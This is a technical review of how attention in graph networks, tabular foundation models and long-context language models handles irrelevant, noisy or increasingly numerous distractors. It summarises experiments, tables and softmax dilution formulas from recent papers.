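For their main test, Mustafa and Burkholz gave every node its own label as its input feature. The network only had to copy that label, so information from neighbours could only interfere. Two tests used the Cora citation graph, one with real labels and one with random labels. Two more used random graphs of 1,000 nodes with about ten neighbours each, one with two random classes and one with eight. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when training error was lowest. GATE is their modified network.

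| Graph and labels | GATv2, 1 layer | GATv2, 2 layers | GATv2, 5 layers | GATE, 1 layer | GATE, 2 layers | GATE, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, real labels | 97.7 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| Cora, random labels | 99.8 | 52.8 | 32.1 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Random graph, 2 classes | 100 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |
| Random graph, 8 classes | 98.4 | 94.8 | 26.0 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 100 |

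One GATv2 layer nearly solved every version, as the conservation law would suggest, but five layers failed badly on two of them. On Cora with random labels, the five-layer network fitted all the training labels but got only 32% of the test labels right, so it had memorised the training nodes instead of learning to copy.

The features here are about as clear as they can be. Fountoulakis and colleagues had proved that suitable attention weights exist when features are clear, but they set the parameters by hand. The deeper networks fail here because training doesn't find such weights. Starting values explain the failure in node attention but not here, since setting the attention parameters to zero at the start gave almost the same accuracies on Cora with random labels (100%, 52.7% and 36.2%).

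The pattern across depths is weaker evidence for the conservation law than it looks, because the effect of small weights on neighbours would compound even if every layer had equally good attention. If each layer left 20% of the weight on the neighbours, only about a third of a node's original features would come through five layers directly.

Mustafa and Burkholz also tracked the self-weight, the attention weight a node gives itself. On Cora with random labels, a one-layer GATv2 network nearly switched off the neighbours, while a two-layer one kept mixing them in. GATE switched them off at both depths.

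However, a low self-weight isn't always a failure in this task, so accuracy is the safer measure. A neighbour with the same label has the same input features, so the first layer of GATv2 must give it the same score as the node itself. In the two-class random graph, about five of a node's ten neighbours share its label, which limits the self-weight to about one sixth. Averaging over nodes with identical features does no harm, and GATv2 scored above 99% accuracy on this graph.

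### Separate parameters for a node and its neighbours

GATE modifies GATv2 by using one attention vector, $a_t$, when a node scores itself and another, $a_s$, when it scores a neighbour. It also replaces LeakyReLU with ReLU, so the hidden units never have negative outputs. Positive values in $a_t$ then raise the self-score and negative values in $a_s$ lower every neighbour's score, which removes the conflict between the two directions of an edge. If the hidden outputs for each pair add up to 7, values of 0.5 in $a_t$ and −0.5 in $a_s$ are enough to give a margin of 7 between the self-score and a neighbour's score. In its simplest form, GATE adds only one parameter per hidden unit.

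The reverse setting lets a node ignore its own features and use those of its neighbours. Mustafa and Burkholz tested this with labels that depended only on the features of nodes up to three steps away. In one test with four-layer networks, GATE scored 89.0 ± 0.5% and GATv2 scored 75.9 ± 7.6%. But GATE compares neighbours with one another in the same way as GATv2, so its separate vectors make it easier to ignore all the neighbours but help less when, for example, three are useful and seven are not.

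A graph network doesn't need attention to be robust to irrelevant neighbours. GraphSAGE concatenates a node's own features with a summary of its neighbours' features instead of mixing the two, so the next layer can give the summary zero weight. On Cora with random labels, GraphSAGE's best test accuracy with five layers was 99.6%, compared with 36.7% for GATv2.

Common additions to the architecture also close much of the gap. On roman-empire, a dataset in which connected nodes rarely share a class, plain GATv2 scored 26.1%, compared with 65.1% for a network that ignored the graph and 75.6% for GATE. In a more usual set-up with normalisation and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, standard graph attention reached 80.9%. A variant that also kept each node's own features separate reached 88.8%, and the corresponding version of GATE reached 89.8%. The failure to ignore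 neighbours is therefore most serious in networks without these additions, which researchers use to isolate the effect of attention but seldom deploy.

In *Not All Neighbors Are Worth Attending to*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried to exclude irrelevant neighbours by adjusting attention weights for dissimilarity. They measure how much two nodes differ in their features and in their position in the graph. In one version, they multiply the original attention weight by $e^{-\beta S_{ij}}$, where $S_{ij}$ is the dissimilarity and $\beta$ is a fixed constant, and then normalise again. This is equivalent to subtracting $\beta S_{ij}$ from the score before the softmax. A node's dissimilarity to itself is zero, so its own score is not reduced. This gives each node an advantage when it ranks itself against its neighbours, even though the underlying scores are static.

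A second version multiplies the weight by $1 - \beta T_{ij}$, where $T_{ij}$ is a softmax over the dissimilarities. He and colleagues describe this as the more radical option because it can reduce a weight to zero. That can happen for one very unusual neighbour, but because the values of $T_{ij}$ add up to one, if ten neighbours are equally dissimilar, each loses at most 10% of its weight before the weights are normalised again.

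Both versions assume that dissimilar neighbours are irrelevant. In Cora, He and colleagues found that most neighbours are far apart by their measure, and concluded that these neighbours are probably irrelevant. But Mustafa and Burkholz report a homophily of 0.83 for Cora, so connected papers usually share a topic. Many of the dissimilar neighbours must therefore still be informative about a paper's topic.

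### Noisy edges in two studies from 2026

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) report the sharpest recent failure in *RoleMAG*. They added edge noise to RedditS, a social-media graph whose nodes have both text and images. As the noise increased, the accuracy of standard graph attention fell from 91.60% to 63.11%. The accuracy of two other graph networks, MMGCN and LGMRec, fell more slowly, but they differ from graph attention in too many ways for a matched comparison.

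A fall in accuracy isn't enough to determine which neighbours received the attention weight. The cause also depends on whether the network trained on the noisy graph and failed to learn which edges to discount, or encountered noise only at test time, when its learned scores failed to carry over. The drop is still notably larger than the one Brody and colleagues found for the same type of network with false edges in the training graph.

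RoleMAG, the new method in that study, still scored 85.0% with 40% noise. It has several advantages over standard graph attention. Its training includes randomly rewired edges as examples of connections that should get low confidence. It also uses structural information, such as how many neighbours two nodes share, and nodes joined by a random edge usually share few or none. Its neighbour weights don't have to add up to one, so it can give low weight to all of a node's neighbours when they are all unreliable.

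Zuo and colleagues also found that a neighbour's relevance can depend on the type of feature. On a graph of grocery products, a classifier that used only text scored 47.3% with all neighbours, 49.4% with neighbours that had similar text and 42.4% with neighbours that had similar images. When the classifier used only images, neighbours with similar images worked best. A single attention weight per edge multiplies all of a neighbour's features, so it cannot keep the useful text and drop the unhelpful image.

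The more encouraging measurement is from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Graph Clustering via Scale Contraction and Graph Structure Learning*. They grouped films using a graph in which an edge's weight counts how often someone rated the two films in succession, and they added random edges as noise. They then compared the average attention on noisy and genuine edges for 604 nodes:

| Neighbours per node | Genuine edges | Noisy edges | Ratio |
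|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 3.3 |
| 26–50 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 4.1 |
| 51–100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 4.8 |

The network learned to give noisy edges less attention, though on average it didn't ignore them. However, Liu and colleagues had modified the standard graph attention network. They added each edge's weight to the attention score, which gave the network direct information about the strength of each connection. They also replaced softmax with a function that sets low attention weights to exactly zero.

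Restoring standard graph attention in the model lowered accuracy on the original film graph from 46.4% to 35.7%. Restoring only softmax lowered it to 44.9%, so exact zeros account for a small part of the gain there. Exact zeros mattered more on two graphs of encounters between ships, where restoring softmax lowered the F1 score, another measure of clustering quality, by 7 and 10 points.

The results are compatible because Zuo and colleagues measured the accuracy of standard attention, while Liu and colleagues measured the weights of a modified version with extra information about the edges. Lower weights on noisy edges didn't make the clustering unusually robust. With 20% more edges, the modified network's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, while GMIM, the strongest competing method on the clean film graph, lost only 1.0 point and finished slightly ahead.

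## What happens when irrelevant, noisy or shifted features enter the attention scores?

A network computes its attention scores from the input's features, so corrupted features also damage the scores that should filter them out. On graphs, attention gave little protection against shifted features. Two proposed remedies, gates and learned temperature, have more support in theory than in tests under noise. Attention does better on tabular data, where a model can use many labelled rows to judge whether a column is relevant, although this also depends on the model's training data.

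### Errors in the scores

In the earlier graph of 20 nodes, 4 relevant nodes score 3 and 16 distractors score 0. If noise in the features adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 to every score, the highest-scoring distractor will score about 3.5 on average, more than a typical relevant node. Softmax makes this worse because it exponentiates the errors. If a distractor's score is 4 too high, its weight relative to any other node is about 55 times what it should be. A longer scoring vector doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors by the same factor as the margin.

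Noisy features can corrupt attention scores. Plain averaging does not use scores, which is why it did better than attention in the block model when features were noisy. Unfamiliar features, such as the unseen colours in the counting task, can also distort the scores.

Attention multiplies all of a neighbour's features by one weight, such as the text and image features of a grocery product, so even perfect scores can't remove a single bad feature from a relevant neighbour. Suppose the neighbour has the features (2, 30), where the 2 is useful and the 30 is an error. It contributes (1, 15) with a weight of 0.5 and (0.02, 0.3) with a weight of 0.01. The error is 15 times as large as the useful value in both cases.

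The network also applies a learned matrix to the features, which could remove the second feature, but only for every node at once. That doesn't help if different nodes have errors in different features. Several attention heads can help if each one uses different features, but Cora has 1,433 features per node and graph attention networks typically have about eight heads.

### Shifted attributes in community detection

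In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) tested six architectures on finding groups of closely connected nodes. Graph convolution, graph attention and GraphSAGE learned from labelled communities, while MinCut, DiffPool and DMoN grouped the nodes without labels. The main synthetic graphs had 1,000 nodes with about 25 neighbours each, and 10% to 50% of their edges connected different communities.

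The researchers added random noise to the node attributes. They raised the mean of the noise from 0 to 4 (a location shift) in one test and its scale from 1 to 20 in another. For comparison, attributes within a community had a standard deviation of 2. They also deleted edges attached to up to 70% of the nodes, choosing the nodes at random or with a preference for nodes on many shortest paths. The score measures how closely the detected communities match the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match.

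Graph attention's score fell by an average of 78% under the largest location shift and 42.5% under the largest change of scale. Deleting edges reduced it by 76% to 85%. GraphSAGE, which has no attention, did a little better in each test. Its score fell by 64% to 79% for location, 29% to 39% for scale and 70% to 80% for deleted edges.

Graph convolution also did badly, as the scores on the Cora citation network show:

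| Network | Clean graph | Largest location shift | Heaviest targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Graph attention | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| DMoN | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

DMoN scored lower than graph attention at the start, but its score fell less under the location shift. The difference was much larger on Pubmed, where DMoN's score fell by 16% and graph attention's by 63%. DMoN optimises a measure of how densely connected each group is, so it may depend less on the attributes. But unlike graph attention, it also learns without labels, which makes it a poor control for the effect of attention.

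Goel and colleagues suggest that location shifts disrupt the patterns that attention weights depend on. They didn't measure the weights, and graph convolution's similar collapse makes this doubtful as the main explanation. The algebra points to something simpler. If the same vector $\delta$ is added to every node's features, any weights that sum to one give

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}(x_j + \delta) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j + \delta$$

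The whole shift therefore reaches the next layer, however the attention weights are divided among neighbours. In the first layer of the original graph attention network, a shared shift can make the weights more or less even but can't change the ranking of neighbours, because it adds the same constant to every pair's score before the LeakyReLU step. The more likely problem is that later layers receive features unlike any in training.

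This would also explain why a change of scale did less damage to all six architectures. Random errors with a mean of zero partly cancel when a network combines 25 neighbours, but a shared shift doesn't cancel.

The edge deletions remove useful neighbours instead of adding misleading ones, so they don't test distraction, and attention can only redistribute weight among the neighbours that remain. Two adversarial attacks, Nettack and Metattack, harmed graph attention less than graph convolution. On graphs with clear communities, Nettack lowered graph attention's score by 0.20, compared with 0.27 for graph convolution, and Metattack lowered it by 0.15, compared with 0.22. So graph attention isn't fragile in every case, but it offers no general defence against shifted features.

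### Gates and learned temperature

*Gating and Learnable Temperature for Graph Attention Mechanisms* proposes a remedy for each of two kinds of feature corruption. When random noise affects every feature of every node, the remedy is a learned temperature $T$ for each layer, which divides the scores before softmax. A higher temperature makes the weights more even, so the network relies less on unreliable scores.

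In the other kind, some features are reliable and others contain meaningless values, and which ones are reliable varies from node to node. Here the remedy is a gate, which multiplies each feature by its own factor between zero and one:

$$g_i = \text{sigmoid}(W_g h_i + b_g)$$

Here $h_i$ contains the node's features, $W_g$ and $b_g$ are learned, and the sigmoid function maps each result to a value between zero and one. For the neighbour with features (2, 30), a gate of (1, 0) would pass on (2, 0), which no single attention weight can do.

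In the "gate-first" version, the network gates the features before it computes the attention scores, so the gate can protect both the scores and the information passed on. In the "post-gate" version, the network computes the scores from the original features and gates only the combined output, after good and bad values from different neighbours have been mixed.

The theorem on temperature uses the two-class block model with noise in every feature, and measures how clearly the attention-weighted sum of the neighbours' true labels indicates the node's own class. The best temperature is trivially no worse than $T = 1$, since the network could always choose that value. When the noise is so extreme that the scores carry no information about the neighbours' classes, the theorem shows that a sufficiently high temperature gives a clearer indication than $T = 1$.

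Uneven weights that are unrelated to relevance make the weighted sum noisier, because its variance is proportional to $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^2$. With ten equally weighted neighbours, this quantity is 0.1. If one neighbour takes half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, it is about 0.28, as if the node had fewer than four equally weighted neighbours. Equal weights are best in this limit, so the theorem shows that learned temperature helps by letting attention return to plain averaging.

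The theorem on gates assumes a perfect gate that sets exactly the meaningless values to zero. Suppose each value has a probability $\rho$ of being replaced by noise. The average score gap between neighbours of the same class and neighbours of the other class is then proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, with or without the gate. At $\rho = 0.3$, 49% of the original gap remains. The gate can't restore the lost signal, but it makes the noisy scores vary less, so they separate the classes more clearly if the replacement noise is strong enough.

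How strong the noise must be depends on the case. At $\rho = 0.3$, with an equal class signal in every feature, the bounds in the proof guarantee less variable scores only when the noise is about eight times as large as the signal. The gate might help at much lower noise levels, but the proof doesn't establish this.

A real gate has to learn what the theorem assumes, and it computes its factors from the same corrupted features. The formula also prevents a gate from closing for both unusually high and unusually low values of a feature, because each factor can move in only one direction as that feature rises and the others stay fixed. The gate could still use the other features as clues.

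The researchers tested both remedies with artificial noise on Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and ogbn-arxiv. The learned temperature generally rose as they added more noise to every feature, and the average gate value fell in several datasets and layers as they made more features unreliable. Both trends match the theory, but they did not report accuracy under noise, and a lower average gate value doesn't show that the gate closed on the unreliable features. So the evidence that these remedies make trained networks more robust is still weak.

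Results on ordinary benchmarks without added noise were mixed. A post-gate raised the accuracy of the original graph attention network from 78.9% to 80.6% on the product graph ogbn-products and from 71.1% to 76.2% on the social network Pokec. It lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 14.4% on the academic graph OAG-Chem. Learned temperature alone made almost no difference on Pokec and lowered accuracy by one point on ogbn-products. Gates also add many parameters, so some of their gains could come from the network's larger size.

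### Irrelevant columns in tables

In tabular data, each row is an example and each column is a feature, so an irrelevant column adds a distractor to every row. A model can treat each column as a separate part of the input and attend across columns. Each feature then gets its own attention weight, which avoids the problem of one weight multiplying a whole node.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared neural networks with tree-based models on real tabular datasets. Adding columns of random numbers hurt a ResNet, which has no attention, more than it hurt the tree-based models or FT-Transformer, which attends across columns. Removing the least informative columns narrowed the gap between the ResNet and the other models. Uninformative columns were common in these datasets, since removing up to half of all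 columns hardly changed the accuracy of one tree-based model.

Their explanation doesn't depend on attention. The ResNet's training procedure is insensitive to rotation, meaning that replacing the columns with certain mixtures of them doesn't affect how well it works. It therefore has no built-in tendency to treat a column such as "age" or "weight" as a unit, and has to learn which directions in the data are useless. FT-Transformer first converts each column into its own vector, which encourages it to keep the columns separate. When the researchers rotated the data at random, the ResNet overtook both FT-Transformer and the tree-based models. FT-Transformer's advantage may therefore come more from keeping the columns separate than from attention.

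More recent systems, called tabular foundation models, are trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic. Given a new table with some labelled rows, they predict the labels of other rows without further training. A prominent example is TabPFN, whose second version alternates between attention across columns and attention across rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) tested TabPFN with added columns of shuffled, uninformative values and found it no more vulnerable to them than the methods used for comparison.

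Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN 1,500 labelled rows with 2 informative columns and examined its predictions and attention weights as they increased the total number of columns from 4 to 512. Accuracy stayed high throughout, and the 2 informative columns always received the most attention. In a table with 8 columns, an early layer attended mainly to the label, middle layers spread attention across the columns, and the last layer concentrated it on the 2 informative ones.

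Columns related to the informative ones were harder to separate. Hu and Ghelichi replaced up to 128 of the random columns with nonlinear transformations of the informative ones. These drew attention away from the originals, which sometimes dropped out of the top two. The predictions didn't get worse. A transformed copy can carry the same evidence as the original, so giving it weight isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes attention weights an unreliable guide to which column determines the answer.

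Attention seems to work better here than on noisy graphs because a model can judge a column from many labelled rows at once. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, analyse a simple version in which the target is a weighted sum of the columns plus noise. For each column, the model can compute

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,y_i$$

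where $x_{ij}$ is the value in row $i$ and column $j$, $y_i$ is the row's label and $n$ is the number of labelled rows. This measures how strongly the column is associated with the target. If only one column is relevant, the best possible prediction uses a softmax across columns with scores proportional to $c_j^2$.

In some of Zhao and colleagues' tests, there are 100 rows and the label noise has a standard deviation of 1.5. $c_j$ then has a random error of 0.15, and the best score is about $22c_j^2$. A relevant column with $c_j = 0.5$ scores about 5.4 and an irrelevant one with $c_j = 0.15$ scores about 0.5, so the relevant column gets about 140 times the weight. In the graph models where noise made attention fail, a score depended on the features of just two nodes, so the errors didn't average out. This calculation shows that good attention weights exist for tables, although Zhao and colleagues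 don't claim that trained models compute them in exactly this way.

### Attention or pretraining?

Zhao and colleagues also compared released models on 42 real datasets, adding up to seven irrelevant columns for each original one. They made the irrelevant columns by shuffling copies of real ones, which kept the values realistic but broke any link with the target. At the highest ratio, the median loss in $R^2$, the share of variation a model explains, was 0.0014 for TabPFN v2 and 0.0713 for TabDPT. TabDPT represents each row as a single token, so it cannot attend to individual columns. Shuffling one irrelevant column only in the rows to be predicted changed TabDPT's predictions more than 8.5 times as much as TabPFN v2's.

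This comparison can't separate the effect of attention from that of pretraining, because the two models also learned from different data. The researchers therefore trained two small transformers on identical synthetic tasks, one with a token for each row and one that alternated between attention across rows and across columns. They measured how far each model was from the best possible prediction, relative to the size of that prediction. The row-based model's error was 0.34 higher than the other model's when one column in ten was relevant, and about 0.63 higher when one in twenty was. When every column was relevant, the two models were almost equally accurate.

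The row-based model was trained on just as many irrelevant columns, so suitable training data alone did not close the gap. The direction of attention clearly mattered, but both models used attention, so the experiment doesn't compare attention with no attention. The models had similar numbers of parameters but differed in depth and in the amount of computation they required, which may account for part of the gap.

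Pretraining also affects robustness. When every column is relevant, the best rule in these tasks shrinks every column's estimated coefficient by the same factor. A model that learned only this rule could not filter out irrelevant columns, even if it could attend to each one. Zhao and colleagues also cite TabPFN-Wide (2025), a version of TabPFN that became more robust to noisy columns after further pretraining for very wide tables. TabDPT's sensitivity fell over successive releases but stayed well above that of TabPFN v2.

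*Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that pretraining on synthetic tables with 30 or 50 columns instead of 10, at 200 rows each, usually made a model's predictions worse. The best results came from tables with 10 columns and 500 rows, whose proportions were closest to those of the test datasets. The experiment didn't test irrelevant columns directly, but it shows that a model's performance depends on the shape of the tables used to pretrain it.

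Hu and Ghelichi regard the cause of TabPFN's own robustness as an open question because nobody has retrained the full model on different kinds of data. Given the controlled comparison, the most plausible cause is a combination of attention across columns, which lets the model weight each feature separately, and pretraining on tasks with irrelevant columns, which teaches it when to do so.

This robustness can fail when many rows repeat the same inputs. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Repeated Measurements Hurt Tabular Foundation Models*, gave models either one measurement or 64 measurements of the target at each of a fixed set of inputs, then tested them on new inputs. The extra measurements contain more information, but they raised TabPFN-v3's median error to 1.6 times its level with single measurements. With three irrelevant columns added, the ratio rose to 3.1. Irrelevant columns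 also amplified the harm in TabDPT and LimiX-2, but hardly affected the newer TabPFN-v3.5.

Part of the cause in TabPFN-v3 resembles a badly chosen temperature. The model scales its attention scores according to the number of rows, and repeated measurements increase that number without adding new inputs. When Liu and colleagues reset the row count used for this scaling but left the table unchanged, irrelevant columns still amplified the harm, but less than before.

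## What happens to attention weights as distractors become more numerous?

As distractors accumulate, the weight on a relevant token falls towards zero (dilution) unless its score margin over them also grows. How fast it falls depends on how closely the distractors resemble the relevant token, since a few close matches can take more weight than thousands of dissimilar tokens. A small weight can still be harmless if the distractors' contributions cancel out or are close to zero.

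### The weight on one relevant token

Suppose one relevant token scores $D$ higher than each of $n$ distractors. If we set the distractors' scores to 0, softmax gives the relevant token a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n} = \frac{1}{1 + n e^{-D}}$$

| Distractors | Weight at $D = 5$ | Margin for a weight of 50% | Margin for a weight of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
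| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

At $D = 5$, the relevant token gets about 148 times the weight of any single distractor, so the AUC stays at 1 even as additional distractors bring the token's weight close to zero.

The relevant token gets half the weight when its margin $D$ equals $\ln n$, so the margin has to rise by about 2.3 each time the number of distractors $n$ grows tenfold. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that to guarantee the relevant token a fixed share of the weight in the worst case, its margin over every distractor must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

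The required margin grows only logarithmically with the number of distractors, so a network may be able to reach it. However, training on short inputs does little to produce such a large margin. With 100 distractors, a margin of 9.2 already gives the relevant token 99% of the weight, and the training signal for the scores has nearly vanished. With 10,000 distractors, the same margin gives the token only 50%.

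### Why bounded scores lead to dispersion

A network could escape dilution if its margins kept growing with the length of the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that many transformers can't do this indefinitely. Their lemma assumes that all scores stay between two limits that don't depend on the number of tokens. If $\delta$ is the distance between those limits and $\theta$ is the temperature, every weight in an input of $n$ tokens satisfies

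$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\delta/\theta} \;\le\; \alpha_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\,e^{\delta/\theta}$$

Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which the researchers call dispersion.

Their theorem shows that a transformer's attention scores are bounded if the vocabulary is finite, every layer is a continuous function, and attention is an ordinary softmax over the whole input with a temperature above zero. A finite vocabulary gives finitely many starting vectors, so they are bounded. Continuous feedforward layers keep them bounded, and so does attention, because a weighted average of bounded vectors is also bounded. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay bounded in every layer, however long the input is. The theorem doesn't cover attention limited to a fixed window or rules that select a single token.

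How soon dispersion matters depends on the size of $\delta$, the spread between the highest and lowest scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. With that spread and input length, no token can hold more than about 7% of the weight. But one head in the larger Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.7, which would in principle let a single token keep half the weight against more than 100 trillion distractors. Dispersion is a practical limit for typical heads, but it may never limit the sharpest ones on a realistic input.

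### Dilution in trained networks

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The task was to name the class of the item with the highest priority. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 53.8% on sets of 1,024. On sets of 16,384 it was 12.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and the attention weights had become nearly uniform.

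Larger sets also make this task harder because the closest distractors have almost the same priority as the target. The average gap between the highest and second-highest priorities is $1/(n+1)$, so it shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. The head then sometimes gives a distractor the highest score. Accuracy therefore falls both because attention is diluted and because the scores are too imprecise.

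A simpler task isolates dilution better. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a one-layer model on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to copy the token a fixed number of positions back, then tested it on inputs of up to 48 tokens. With rotary position encoding, which represents positions by their relative distance, the head gave the most weight to the correct position at every length. That weight closely followed the dilution formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.94. When the target was the token just before the last one, the fitted weight fell from about 0.87 at 16 tokens to 0.54 at 48, but accuracy fell only from 100% to 83%.

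Some failures on long inputs have causes other than dilution. When Singh and colleagues gave each position its own learned vector, accuracy dropped to about 7% as soon as the input exceeded the training length. Training had never updated the vectors for the new positions, so the network attended to the wrong place.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, found a much steeper fall in a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to name which of 256 documents in its input best answers a query, then tested it on 500 to 10,000 documents. In one late layer, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000.

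This share compares the lengths of vectors, so it isn't exactly an attention weight, but the drop looks too steep for dilution alone. If the margin stayed fixed, odds of ten to one with 500 documents would fall to one to two with 10,000, a share of about one third. The relevant document's own score also fell as the collection grew, which the formula doesn't predict.

With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in that layer ranked the right document first for 33% of queries, while the model named it for only 18.8%. Requiring only one correct head is a lenient criterion, but the gap suggests that some of the loss occurred after the scores had identified the document.

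### Why generating more text may not restore the evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which might seem to give them more chances to find the evidence. Bansal and colleagues argue that this doesn't work if attention has already lost it. Their score-dilution lemma allows for distractors with different scores. If at least $k$ distractors score no more than $\Delta$ below the relevant token, its weight is at most

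$$\frac{1}{1 + k e^{-\Delta}}$$

With 100 distractors at most 1 point below it, the limit is about 2.6%, whatever the other tokens score.

The same limit applies when a newly generated token attends to the input. The evidence's share of the token's attention output can't exceed the weight the token gives it. If a hundred generated tokens each give the evidence 1% of their weight, a later token that attends to them receives an average of their outputs, in which the evidence's share is still about 1%. Generating more text with the same attention parameters therefore can't recover the evidence unless one of the new tokens first gives it substantial weight.

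That exception could matter a lot because each generated token has its own query. When a model writes down what it is looking for, the new query may match the evidence better than the original question did. The proof also covers only a single attention layer. It shows how extra reasoning can fail, but not that failure is inevitable. In tests with Qwen3 models, the benefit of extra reasoning did shrink as inputs grew.

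### Distractors with different scores

The simple formula gives all distractors the same score, which is unrealistic for text. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that, in attention heads that find relevant passages, tokens from passages similar to the relevant one scored about 5.8 points higher than tokens from dissimilar passages. One token from a similar passage therefore adds about as much to the softmax denominator as 340 dissimilar ones, and 300 such tokens take about as much weight as 100,000 dissimilar ones.

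Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this into a general rule. They count the tokens whose scores are within a distance $t$ of the highest score, including the highest-scoring token itself, and call this number $N(t)$. The critical quantity is

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

We can make softmax sharper by multiplying all the scores by a factor $\beta$. If $\beta$ grows more slowly than $\Lambda$ as inputs get longer, the difference between the two largest weights disappears. If $\beta$ grows faster, the top token gets all the weight.

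For example, suppose the top token has 10 competitors 1 point below it and 10,000 competitors 10 points below it. The close group gives $\ln 11 / 1 \approx 2.4$ and the full set gives $\ln 10{,}011 / 10 \approx 0.9$, so the 10 close competitors determine how much sharpening is needed. Without sharpening, the top token has about 19% of the weight. Multiplying the scores by 2.4 raises that share to about 52%.

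If all $n$ distractors score the same amount below the top token, $\Lambda$ grows with $\log n$, as in the simple formula. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, $\Lambda$ grows only with $\sqrt{\log n}$, and other arrangements of scores can require $(\log n)^2$. Tests by Hayase and Karakida also found no universal rule. The best power of $\log n$ was between 2 and 2.5 for Qwen-7B-Chat on inputs longer than those in training, but 0.4 to 0.5 for a small model that learned its own factor for each length. The two tests used different measures, which may explain part of the difference. Sharpening helps only if the top token is relevant.

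If distractor scores are random, adding distractors also makes it more likely that one of them scores very high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analyse independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$. As in the analysis by Barnfield and colleagues, the highest of $n$ such scores is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, or about $3.0\sigma$ for 100 distractors. They prove that the relevant token's score must grow at least this fast as $n$ increases to maintain accuracy, assuming the model can do no better than a baseline guess when the token's weight is too low.

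Matching the best distractor's score requires slower than logarithmic growth, but it is a minimum requirement and doesn't guarantee the relevant token a large weight. With 10,000 distractors and $\sigma = 1$, a relevant token with a score of 4.3 would roughly match the best distractor but receive only about 0.4% of the weight, because it adds 74 to the softmax denominator while the distractors together add about 16,500. It would need a score of about 9.7 to receive half the weight.

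### Distractors in correlated clusters

Distractors often come in groups, such as passages from one source or copies of the same record. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, distinguishes two effects of this grouping. If the number of distractors is fixed, making the scores within each group more alike tends to lower the distractors' total weight, because there are fewer independent chances of a very high score. Adding copies raises the total weight, because each copy adds a term to the denominator.

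Park's model has about $e^{\alpha_1 d}$ groups with $e^{\alpha_2 d}$ distractors each, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Scores in the same group have correlation $\rho$. As $d$ grows, the relevant token's weight approaches one if its score, divided by $d$, is above a certain threshold. The threshold depends on how attention treats the groups:

- Ordinary attention at its best temperature has a threshold of $\sqrt{2(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)}$ when $\rho \le \alpha_1/(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)$, and $\sqrt{2\rho\alpha_1}+\sqrt{2(1-\rho)\alpha_2}$ when the correlation is higher.
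- Dividing each distractor's weight by the size of its group lowers the threshold to $\sqrt{2\alpha_1}$.
- Averaging the scores in each group before softmax lowers it to $\sqrt{2\rho\alpha_1}$.

The table compares these thresholds when $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$, in units of $\sqrt{\alpha_1}$:

| Correlation within groups | Ordinary attention | Dividing by group size | Averaging scores |
|---|---|---|---|
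| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.34 |

Dividing by group size removes the advantage larger groups get from having more tokens, but one unusually high score can still give a group too much weight. Averaging removes both the size advantage and most of the random variation in scores. Both methods require knowing the groups in advance, and the theorem assumes that the relevant token is alone in its group.

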